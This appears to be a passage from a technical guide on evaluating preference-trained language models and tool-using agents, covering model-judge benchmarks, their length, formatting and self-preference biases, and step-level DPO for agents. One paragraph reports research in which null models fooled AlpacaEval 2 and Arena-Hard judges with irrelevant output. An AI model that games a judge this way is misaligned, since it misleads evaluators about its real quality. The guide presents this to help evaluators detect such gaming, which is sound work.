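MATH was already saturated for these models, with six of the seven scoring within a point of each other. MBPP+ scores are far from 100%, but they also vary little between models and barely change from one stage of Olmo 3's training to the next. AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and OMEGA were much more informative, and OMEGA had the most room for improvement.

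Small models released since then may leave less room for improvement on these tests, so an evaluator should recheck the tests in a pilot. MATH may still be useful for models that answer directly, since the 7B Instruct model scored only 65.1% on it after SFT.

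## Testing open-ended answers with human or model judges

A program can't grade open-ended answers such as a business plan or an account of a legal dispute, so a person or a language model has to decide which of two answers is better. Much of the published evidence for newer preference losses comes from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. Both combine hundreds of verdicts into one win rate and offer an incomplete correction for the judge's known biases.

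### How AlpacaEval 2 produces a score

AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 prompts that resemble what visitors asked Alpaca, an early open chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a comparison answer to each prompt and is also the judge. It compares the two answers, presented in random order, and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate.

This raw win rate depends heavily on the length of the answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers with those it gave when asked to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers won against the standard ones 22.9% of the time, and the detailed answers won 64.3% of the time.

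Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + \phi \tanh(d/s) + c\,\gamma_x\big).$$

$a$ measures how good the tested model is relative to the comparison model. The middle term is the effect of length, where $d$ is how much longer the tested answer is and $s$ is the standard deviation of $d$ over the prompts. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph has less effect than the one before. The last term adjusts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

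Suppose $a = -0.4$ and $\phi = 0.6$, every answer is one standard deviation longer than its comparison answer, and the prompt term is zero. The raw win rate is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.76)$, or 51%, and the corrected win rate is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions. The correction also lowered the win rate of one Mistral model trained with DPO, which wrote long answers, from 34.9% to 30.0%. It raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, which wrote shorter ones, from 29.0% to 40.4%.

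Length still has some effect on length-controlled win rates. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the length instructions given to one trained model moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. That range is wider than the gap of about five points that Gorbatovski and colleagues measured between pairwise and pointwise losses on their 8B model.

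The regression also can't separate the effect of length from $a$ when a model's answers are all much longer than the comparison answers. It estimates that effect from differences between prompts, and in this case the length term is nearly the same for every prompt. Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of $\phi$ to stop people from gaming the correction by truncating a model's weak answers. This penalty tends to push whatever could belong to either term into $a$, where it counts as quality. The correction doesn't adjust for lists, other formatting or the judge's preference for its own style of answer.

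### How Arena-Hard produces a score

Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, most of them technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the chatbot voting site. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. Li and colleagues kept prompts with at least six, dropped topics with a low average count, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

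In the 2024 version, an older GPT-4 model supplies the comparison answers and GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with the comparison answer on a five-point scale. Strong preferences count for more than slight ones. It judges each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, so each model receives 1,000 verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model converts these into a win rate against the comparison model.

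Style control, an optional correction, adds features to the Bradley–Terry model for answer length and the densities of headers, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues tested it by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style.

| Instruction to Llama 3.1 70B | Raw score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More markdown formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
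| No markdown formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Style control removed the nine-point gain from extra detail. But it put the version with more markdown almost seven points below the default, even though their raw scores were about the same. Either the extra formatting made the answers worse in some other way, or the correction subtracted too much. If two training methods produce differently formatted answers, evaluators should report both the raw and style-controlled scores. Style control also does not correct for the effects of tone or of a judge favouring related models.

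### The case for model judges

Model judges are cheap. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) estimates that evaluating one model costs about $10 on AlpacaEval 2 and $20 on Arena-Hard, or $2 with GPT-4o judging the Arena-Hard prompts. At $20 a model, evaluating a pilot with nine training runs would cost $180. Human evaluation takes much longer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) needed six days and 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena to compare a small group of models.

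Judges can also score answers to tasks that automatic checkers can't handle. An evaluation limited to mathematics and code would leave out much of what people ask chatbots to do, and a method that improves checkable answers may do little for the rest.

A judge can be useful even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Frick and colleagues found that the best judges matched only about 68% of individual human votes, excluding ties. Yet GPT-4o's verdicts on the same comparisons ranked 20 models in almost the same order as the votes did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of comparisons, but adding more prompts doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one method.

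Where a checker exists, it's usually a better choice than a judge. Frick and colleagues gave model judges pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Arena-Hard's judging prompt, picked the correct solution for 86% of pairs from the MATH benchmark but only 54% of pairs of short programs. With AlpacaEval's prompt, its accuracy on MATH fell to 63%. Newer judges probably do better, but an evaluator should measure a judge's accuracy before relying on it to recognise correct code.

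### Length, formatting and tone

Preference optimisation often makes answers longer, so a judge's preference for longer answers can be mistaken for progress in training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this by running PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of OpenAI models then compared the answers with those of the SFT model. Length-only PPO won 56% of comparisons on a question-answering dataset and 64% on a dialogue dataset, while PPO with a learned reward model won 58% and 63%.

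Length alone did not determine the judges' choices. The longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than those from length-only PPO. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and led the model to write more descriptive answers, so some of the improvement may have been real. But a reward for length contains almost no information from the preference labels, so beating the SFT model under such a judge is weak evidence that a model has learned from those labels.

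*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measures several biases separately. For each bias, it uses pairs of answers made to differ in one respect but deserve a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred one kind of answer minus the share on which it preferred the other. Zero means no bias, and 1 means the judge always preferred the first kind.

| Judge | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter |
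|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown was the larger bias for four of the five judges, but AlpacaEval's correction doesn't account for it. Readers might find markdown clearer, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time. The human sample is small, and Claude's −0.12 for length could be chance because it comes from only 50 pairs. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so evaluators should repeat the test on the judge they plan to use.

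A judge's scores can also depend more on tone than on accuracy. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a DPO-trained model's Arena-Hard answers in different ways. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%, and compressing them as much as possible by 63%. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model, and compression may have removed useful explanation. Still, a benchmark is a poor test of accuracy if an error in every answer lowers the score so little.

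Feuer and colleagues also ran DPO with UltraFeedback on three Llama-3-8B models, each already trained on different SFT data, and compared the judged scores with scores on tests that have known answers.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
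| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score, while its world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error, but the five-point gain in safety exceeds it. The Arena-Hard gain may still be real, since a model can become more helpful without learning new facts. But a higher Arena-Hard score can't replace tests of knowledge.

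### Answer order

Two measurements of order bias seem to conflict. Soumik found almost none, with scores of at most 0.04. But when Liu and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4o changed its preference in 58.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard.

The results probably differ because Soumik gave judges two identical answers and let them declare a tie, while Liu and colleagues used real answers and required GPT-4o to choose one without explaining its reasoning. A judge that picked at random would change its choice in half of the comparisons, so 58.3% suggests that position decided many of the close ones.

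Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels a consistent preference for one position, but it doesn't recover the information lost when the judge changes its verdict after the order is swapped. If that happens on 58.3% of 805 prompts, only about 340 prompts help to separate the two models. Randomising the order, as AlpacaEval does, also prevents either model from consistently benefiting from its position, but it leaves more noise in each verdict and doesn't measure how often the judge reverses itself.

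### When the judge resembles the training signal

GPT-4 labelled the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers in AlpacaEval 2. A model trained on UltraFeedback can therefore score well on AlpacaEval 2 by learning GPT-4's preferences, including mistaken ones.

Good evidence shows that model judges favour related models. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge 23 models, it ranked an earlier version of itself first, while human votes placed that version third. The effect may be larger on scores than on rankings. Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%. All three judges still ranked five models in the same order, but those models differed much more in ability than two DPO variants usually do.

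These results concern judges rating their own answers, and a judge may favour a model trained on its labels more or less than that. An evaluator can measure this by training two copies of the same SFT model, each on labels from a different, unrelated model, and having both labellers judge both copies. If each labeller gives the copy trained on its own labels a higher win rate than the other labeller does, part of the gain comes from the copy matching its labeller's particular preferences.

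Choosing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, can introduce a similar bias. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, but differences in style give their judged scores a standard deviation of two points. If a reward model picks the checkpoint it scores highest, and its scores correlate at 0.8 with the judge's, the chosen checkpoint's judged score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Using new prompts for the final test removes luck with particular prompts, but not a preference for style that the reward model and judge share. The final judge should therefore be unrelated to whatever labelled the data or chose the checkpoint.

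Deliberate optimisation against a judge can earn high scores for worthless answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that gave the same irrelevant output to every prompt. The best one reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 83.0% on Arena-Hard, matching or beating the leading real models of the time. Its output confused the judge about which text to compare. Outputs that simply praised their own quality won less than 1% of comparisons. DPO on normal data is unlikely to produce such an output, and the attack targeted a 2023 version of GPT-4. But the result shows that an answer could score well on these benchmarks without any relevant content, so evaluators should read a sample of the winning answers.

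### How well the scores predict human votes

The length correction that Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 23 models and a 2025 version of the Arena rankings that adjusts for style. They also averaged each benchmark's rankings with those from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

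| Benchmark | Correlation alone | Correlation with IFEval added |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.761 | 0.891 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.936 |
| IFEval | 0.919 | |

IFEval alone reached a correlation of 0.919, and adding AlpacaEval raised it only to 0.925, so the rise from 0.746 to 0.925 is weak evidence that the two tests complement each other. Arena-Hard added a little more. Liu and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval's correlation fell because the newer, stronger models are harder to rank.

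Even a high correlation wouldn't show that a benchmark can compare training methods. The 23 models range from 2 billion to 405 billion parameters, and many tests can rank models that differ this much. Two models trained from the same SFT model with different losses may be only a couple of points apart and differ mostly in style. IFEval is still worth adding because it costs almost nothing to run and its checks don't depend on a judge's preferences, though a model can meet a word limit and still give bad advice.

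### Why a better reward model on paper may not train a better model

Many developers use a reward model to label preference pairs, and benchmarks may offer a quick way to choose one. These benchmarks usually measure how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Frick and colleagues tested whether this accuracy predicts the quality of the model trained on the labels.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored the answers, and each model's scores determined a separate set of preference pairs. The chosen answer in each pair was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the rest. The researchers trained one DPO model on each set, then put all nine on Chatbot Arena without revealing their names.

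| Reward model used for labelling | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 |
| *No DPO* | *1178* |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 |

Four of the nine DPO models scored below the model they started from, though by too little to rule out chance. The best gained 38 points, enough to win about 55% of comparisons with the original. Larger reward models weren't reliably better, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 produced a clearly better model than the 20-billion-parameter version.

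Scores on RewardBench, the leading reward-model benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with these results. Frick and colleagues had deliberately chosen popular, high-scoring reward models, and correlations within such a narrow group can be weak or even reversed, so the finding doesn't make a low RewardBench score desirable. It does show that RewardBench couldn't pick the best of the top reward models.

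The way DPO uses a reward model helps to explain why. A benchmark averages over many pairs, but in this experiment the chosen answer was always the highest-scoring of 16. If a reward model overrates an unusual kind of answer, that kind will often score highest and training will reinforce it, even if the reward model ranks most pairs correctly. Benchmark pairs may also come from other models or contain artificial errors, while the training pairs here came from the model being trained. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the results better than its average did.

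Scores on one reward model benchmark, built from Chatbot Arena votes and problems with checkable answers, had a correlation of up to 0.77 with the scores of models trained using those reward models. That figure is probably optimistic, because its developers compared many measures using only nine models. A benchmark can still help to reject bad reward models, but the final choice requires a short training run with each remaining candidate and a test of the resulting models.

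### Validating a judge on the evaluator's own prompts

A judge that agrees with people on a public benchmark may not agree with them on other prompts. Before the main comparison, the evaluator should check the judge against people, using prompts from the same source as the test and answers from the models being compared. Pairs that include a much weaker model's answers make the judge look better than it is, as the summaries from PPO at a poor setting did in the original DPO experiments.

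If agreement is around 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way with 400 pairs and nine points with 100. A sample of 100 pairs is therefore enough to detect a useless judge but not to choose between two decent ones.

At least two people should label each pair of answers, without knowing which model wrote which. Their agreement with each other is a baseline for the judge's agreement with them. In the original comparison of DPO with PPO, people agreed with each other 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 67% of the time. A perfect judge, one that always picked the answer most people prefer, might still do better. If the majority is the same size on every pair, 65% agreement between two people means that about 77% of people share the majority view, so a perfect judge would match one person's label about 77% of the time. If people are unanimous on some pairs and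 evenly split on the rest, a perfect judge would match only 65% of the time. Collecting more labels on some of the pairs shows which case is closer to the truth.

The direction of the judge's errors matters more than their number. Suppose people prefer method A to method B in 200 of 400 pairs, a win rate of 50%, and the judge disagrees with them on 80 pairs. If 40 of those errors favour A and 40 favour B, the judge also gives A a win rate of 50%. If all 80 favour A, the judge gives it a win rate of 70%. The judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs in both cases. The evaluator should therefore count the errors that favour each method, and check whether the answers they favour tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

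A model judge can give an answer the same score every time and still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small model judges score 300 answers three times each. The judges gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine people. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the correlations may differ for better answers.

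Swapping the order of the two answers is a more useful check. The evaluator should report how often the verdict changes and count each reversal as half a win for each model. If nearly half of the verdicts change, either the judge needs a better prompt or the answers may be too similar to rank. Soumik improved Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% by using both orders and asking for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. The same changes made almost no difference to GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators who try several judging prompts should use part of the human-labelled pairs to choose one and measure its agreement with people on the rest.

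A second judge from another developer helps expose biases that the first judge shares with the training labels. Li and colleagues found that combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro raised Arena-Hard's rank correlation with human votes from 0.93 to 0.97. But two judges can also share a bias, as four of the five judges Soumik tested did for markdown, so agreement between judges doesn't replace human labels. If the judges disagree about which method is better, the evaluator should use the remaining human labels on the pairs where their verdicts differ.

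## Testing on long tasks that use tools

An agent here is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a shop's database, and read the results before it acts again. Changing a customer's order may take it a dozen actions. Each action affects what the agent sees next, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the attempt is often scored only at the end. Anyone who applies DPO to such tasks has to choose whether a preference pair compares two whole attempts, two single steps, or two attempts that share a beginning.

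### What a pair can compare

Tool results and customers' replies have the same probability under the trained model and the reference model, so they cancel out of the log-ratio. The implicit reward of a whole attempt is therefore a sum over the agent's own actions,

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $s_t$ is everything the agent has seen by then. Suppose a customer wants a refund, and the shop's rules allow refunds only to the card that paid.

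| Step | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the customer by email | Find the customer by name and postcode |
| 2 | Open the order | Open the order |
| 3 | Refund the original card | Refund a gift card |

Both ways of finding the customer are fine, but the DPO loss depends only on the two sums. With β = 0.1, lowering the log-probability of the gift-card refund by 4 cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.513. Lowering the log-probability of the harmless lookup by 4 cuts the loss by the same amount but leaves the wrong refund as likely as before. Each update penalises every action in the failed attempt equally, except where both attempts have the same action and the same history, because those terms cancel.

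Much of this averages out over many pairs, since lookups by name also occur in successful attempts. GRPO relies on the same averaging. It gives every action in an attempt the same credit. *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal credit can reinforce errors in successful attempts and suppress useful steps in failed ones. The outcome of an attempt also depends partly on luck, since one may succeed only because the customer happened to mention the order number.

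A step pair avoids the problem by comparing two possible next actions after the same history, but this requires a way to tell which action is better. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, inferred this from the outcome by matching failed and successful attempts at the same task, finding where they diverged, and pairing the two next actions. This method assumes that the difference at that point caused the failure. In the refund example, it would treat the lookup as the cause. Tang therefore used the benchmark's own annotations to drop pairs whose rejected action was correct, or whose successful attempt had already gone wrong. The filter removed 57% of candidate pairs for retail tasks and 12% to 26% in three other domains.

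The history in each preference pair must also match what the agent will receive in use. Tang's first version trained the agent without the planning instructions it received at test time, and average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296.

### Agentic-DPO

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, build step pairs from expert traces, which are recordings of correct actions. They first run SFT on the traces and then repeat the following steps for several rounds:

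1. At a state from a trace, the current model proposes four actions.
2. A program discards proposals that it can't parse or that match the expert's tool and arguments.
3. The most probable remaining proposal becomes the rejected action, and the expert's action becomes the chosen one.
4. The model trains on these pairs with a DPO loss plus an SFT term.

The agent never carries out the proposed actions, so training needs no live environment. Chen and Yuille also show the model each decision in several formats, for example with renamed tools or a different call syntax, so that it learns to prefer an action rather than a format.

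The method treats any departure from the expert as a mistake, even if it would have worked. Good alternatives can be common. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), 94 of 98 successful attempts by agents operating simulated apps used different sequences of calls.

#### The three benchmarks

StableToolBench tests whether a model picks the right tool and arguments for a request. Chen and Yuille made an altered version with nine kinds of change that don't affect the correct decision, such as shuffled arguments, missing descriptions or extra irrelevant tools. Only two of the nine resemble the formats used in training.

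In τ-bench retail, the agent serves a customer played by another language model and has to follow a shop's rules while changing the shop's database. Mind2Web consists of recorded tasks on real websites, where the model has to choose the right page element and operation at each step. Its three test splits cover new websites, new domains, and new tasks on familiar websites.

The baselines included ordinary SFT, SFT with the extra formats, GRPO and exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which applies DPO to whole successful and failed attempts. The models were Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. All scores are percentages averaged over three seeds.

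| Test | Model | SFT | SFT, extra formats | ETO | GRPO | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, original | 2B | 57.1 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 90.9 |
| | 9B | 78.5 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 | 94.1 |
| StableToolBench, altered | 2B | 52.3 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 85.5 |
| | 9B | 74.2 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| τ-bench retail | 2B | 18.0 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 32.1 | 35.2 |
| | 4B | 20.4 | 26.5 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 38.5 |
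| | 9B | 21.7 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 40.0 | 41.4 |
| Mind2Web | 2B | 35.4 | 42.1 | 48.5 | – | 52.3 |
| | 9B | 45.6 | 52.4 | 56.8 | – | 64.4 |

Agentic-DPO comes first in every row, but only τ-bench tests complete long tasks. Mind2Web scores single steps after a recorded history, and the StableToolBench scores apparently do too, since the paper's appendix mentions a "single-turn exact-match evaluation". With single-step scoring, the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. If errors on Mind2Web were independent, a model that got 64.4% of steps right would complete about 1% of ten-step tasks. The Mind2Web score also averages the three splits, so it doesn't show whether the gain shrinks on unfamiliar websites or domains.

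The τ-bench results support the worry about whole-attempt pairs. With the 9B model, ETO did no better than SFT, and its standard deviation over the three seeds was 11.8 points. But ETO clearly beat SFT with the two smaller models, so whole-attempt pairs don't always fail.

The contribution of the rejected actions is less clear. Dynamic fine-tuning, a reweighted form of SFT that uses no rejected actions, scored 33.0% on τ-bench with the 9B model, more than half the way from SFT's score to Agentic-DPO's. Chen and Yuille also estimate that the preference term's initial push is at most about a tenth as strong as the SFT term's. Some of Agentic-DPO's gain over SFT could therefore come from further imitation, unless the SFT baselines had as many updates. Training with the same loss but without the preference term would show how much that term adds.

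The reported results on altered inputs are inconsistent for one baseline, the 2B model trained by SFT with the extra formats. It scores 81.1% in the main results, but its scores for the nine kinds of change in the appendix average 61.3%. Agentic-DPO's lead over this baseline is about four points in the main results and 26 in the appendix.

### Whether the comparison is fair to GRPO

On τ-bench with the 9B model, Agentic-DPO leads GRPO by 1.4 points, but the standard deviations over seeds are 3.5 and 2.5 points, so the two are effectively tied. Agentic-DPO leads by 3.1 points with each of the smaller models, where the standard deviations are below two points.

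GRPO probably used far more compute than Agentic-DPO. A GRPO update took 13.6 times as long as an SFT update because GRPO needs fresh conversations for every update, while an Agentic-DPO update took 1.6 times as long. This estimate assumes that both methods ran for similar numbers of updates, and Chen and Yuille don't report scores at equal compute.

In other ways, the set-up may have favoured Agentic-DPO. All the methods had access to the same traces, but Agentic-DPO learns from the expert's action at every step, while GRPO's own updates use only the rewards of the model's attempts. The comparison is therefore useful to a developer who already has good traces, but it provides little evidence about tasks for which no expert exists.

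Chen and Yuille don't state whether GRPO and ETO received the extra formats, which raised SFT's score on τ-bench by two to six points. That gain is as large as Agentic-DPO's lead over GRPO. They also don't state whether the τ-bench traces and test tasks are separate. Any overlap would most help the methods that imitate traces.

Plain GRPO is also a weak baseline for reinforcement learning on agent tasks, so beating it is not enough to show that a preference method beats reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to compare GRPO with newer methods that give credit to individual steps. On the simulated shopping site WebShop, GRPO succeeded on 56.8% of tasks and their method, BLPO, on 74.0%. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the scores were 72.8% and 94.0%.

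### Evidence from other studies

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* provides the clearest independent comparison, from a team that had developed neither DPO nor GRPO. The team trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with several methods on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across simulated apps.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| DMPO, a form of DPO for whole attempts | 59.0% |
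| GRPO | 58.0% |
| DPO on pairs found by tree search | 57.0% |
| LOOP, the study's own variant of PPO | 71.3% |

The two preference methods matched GRPO, but LOOP, another reinforcement-learning method, beat all three by at least 12 points. DMPO trained on fresh attempts from the current model, so old data doesn't explain its lower score. Each score is the average of five evaluations of one trained model, so the results don't measure variation between training runs. The researchers also had more reason to tune LOOP than the other methods.

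Weaker evidence comes from *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which fine-tuned a model that writes plans for another agent to follow. The agent's success rate was 0.21 with DPO and 0.18 with GRPO, and the number of unsolved instructions differed by only nine.

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent offline with SFT and then DPO on about 21,000 pairs of whole attempts. DPO raised the agent's score on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, from 47.6% to 51.5%. They conclude that online reinforcement learning isn't necessary for strong research agents. But WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, scored higher on three of their six benchmarks and lower on the other three. The two agents also learned from different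 data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

The type of test may matter as much as the algorithm. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) scored individual responses by whether their tool calls matched the reference calls exactly. SFT alone beat both GRPO and SFT followed by GRPO in 15 of 18 settings where the training and test data came from the same source. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead tested complete travel plans. Its 7B model succeeded on 19.7% of requests after SFT and 62.8% after GRPO. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept the SFT stage small, which accounts for some of the gap, but an evaluator who tested only individual responses could easily miss what reinforcement learning adds.

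### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of attempts that pass every final check | Attempts that are nearly right but still fail |
| Repeated success | Chance that $k$ attempts at a task all succeed | Unreliable behaviour |
| Invalid actions | Share of actions that the parser or tool rejects | Damage to the format of calls |
| Steps | Average per attempt, and share of attempts that reach the limit | Loops and needless searches |
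| Cost | Tokens, tool fees and time per successful task | Gains that come from spending more |

Partial scores can be much higher than the task success rate. After SFT, the 7B model in the travel study passed 77.1% of the common-sense checks and 40.6% of the checks on requirements such as budget, but only 19.7% of its plans passed every check.

Repeated success matters because a customer-service agent that handles a request correctly today should also do so tomorrow. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, an unbiased estimate of the chance that $k$ attempts would all succeed is

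$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Pass^k estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, pass^1 is 0.75 and pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. The benchmark's score is the average of pass^k over tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and an agent that solves every task half the time both average 50%, but their pass^4 scores are 50% and about 6%. AppWorld has a related measure, which counts a scenario as complete only if the agent succeeds on every variant of the task.

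Error rates can reveal problems that an average reward doesn't show. Tang tested a 9-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. DPO raised the average reward in the airline domain from 0.667 to 0.713, but the share of attempts with missing arguments also rose, from 2% to 6%. In the telecom domain, about half of all attempts used up their 50 steps, mostly before the agent had tried to fix anything, and DPO didn't help. A reader who saw only the telecom reward might have wrongly concluded that the agent was choosing bad fixes.

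Tang trained, selected and tested on the same tasks, so the gains don't show that the agent would do better on new ones. The chosen actions had an average implicit reward of +0.03 in the run that Tang kept, but −0.28 and −1.16 in two discarded runs. Those two runs had larger margins between chosen and rejected actions, yet one did badly in banking and the other in airline and retail. Separate log-probabilities for chosen and rejected actions, recommended earlier for single answers, are therefore also useful for agents.

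An evaluation should also report how much money and time training took. When Zhou and colleagues tried GRPO on their research agent, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. Their offline training had no search fees, though collecting the attempts it used also required searches.

Evaluating strong models may require longer tests. Conversations in *TRIP-Bench*, a travel-planning benchmark, can have 15 user turns and more than 150 tool calls. Even advanced models succeeded on at most half of the tasks in its easy split and fewer than 10% of those in its hard subsets.

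### Simulated users and faulty checkers

A language model that plays a customer can forget a detail, reveal too much or end the conversation early. If such errors spoiled 10% of conversations at random, an agent that never made a mistake would score 90% on single attempts and only 66% on pass^4. Random errors affect every method alike, but a method that trains in conversation with the simulated customer can also learn patterns in its behaviour. GRPO trains this way on τ-bench, while Agentic-DPO doesn't. Evaluators should read a sample of failed conversations to see whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault, and repeat the final test with a different model as the customer.

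Wu and colleagues found that random tool failures could noticeably degrade an agent's performance, so every method should face the same failures, ideally replayed from a recording.

The program that decides whether an attempt succeeded may also be wrong. Suppose it rejects 20% of correct results and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. Two agents with true success rates of 50% and 60% would score 45% and 52%, so their gap would shrink from ten points to seven. If one agent's correct solutions look less like the reference solution, the program may reject more of them, which could reverse the ranking.

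Such errors are common in at least one large collection of tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a set of software repair tasks graded by hidden tests. Two language models looked for tests that required something the task description didn't mention. The audit counted an error only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that a model judged reasonable, and it found such errors in 55% of 2,001 tasks. In one task, adding a sentence to the description raised the agent's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

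The errors were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a training set drawn from the original collection, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a faulty test of this kind, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In addition, about a quarter of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged test conditions by hand and agreed that the description and code left 33 of them open. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the problem is clearly large.

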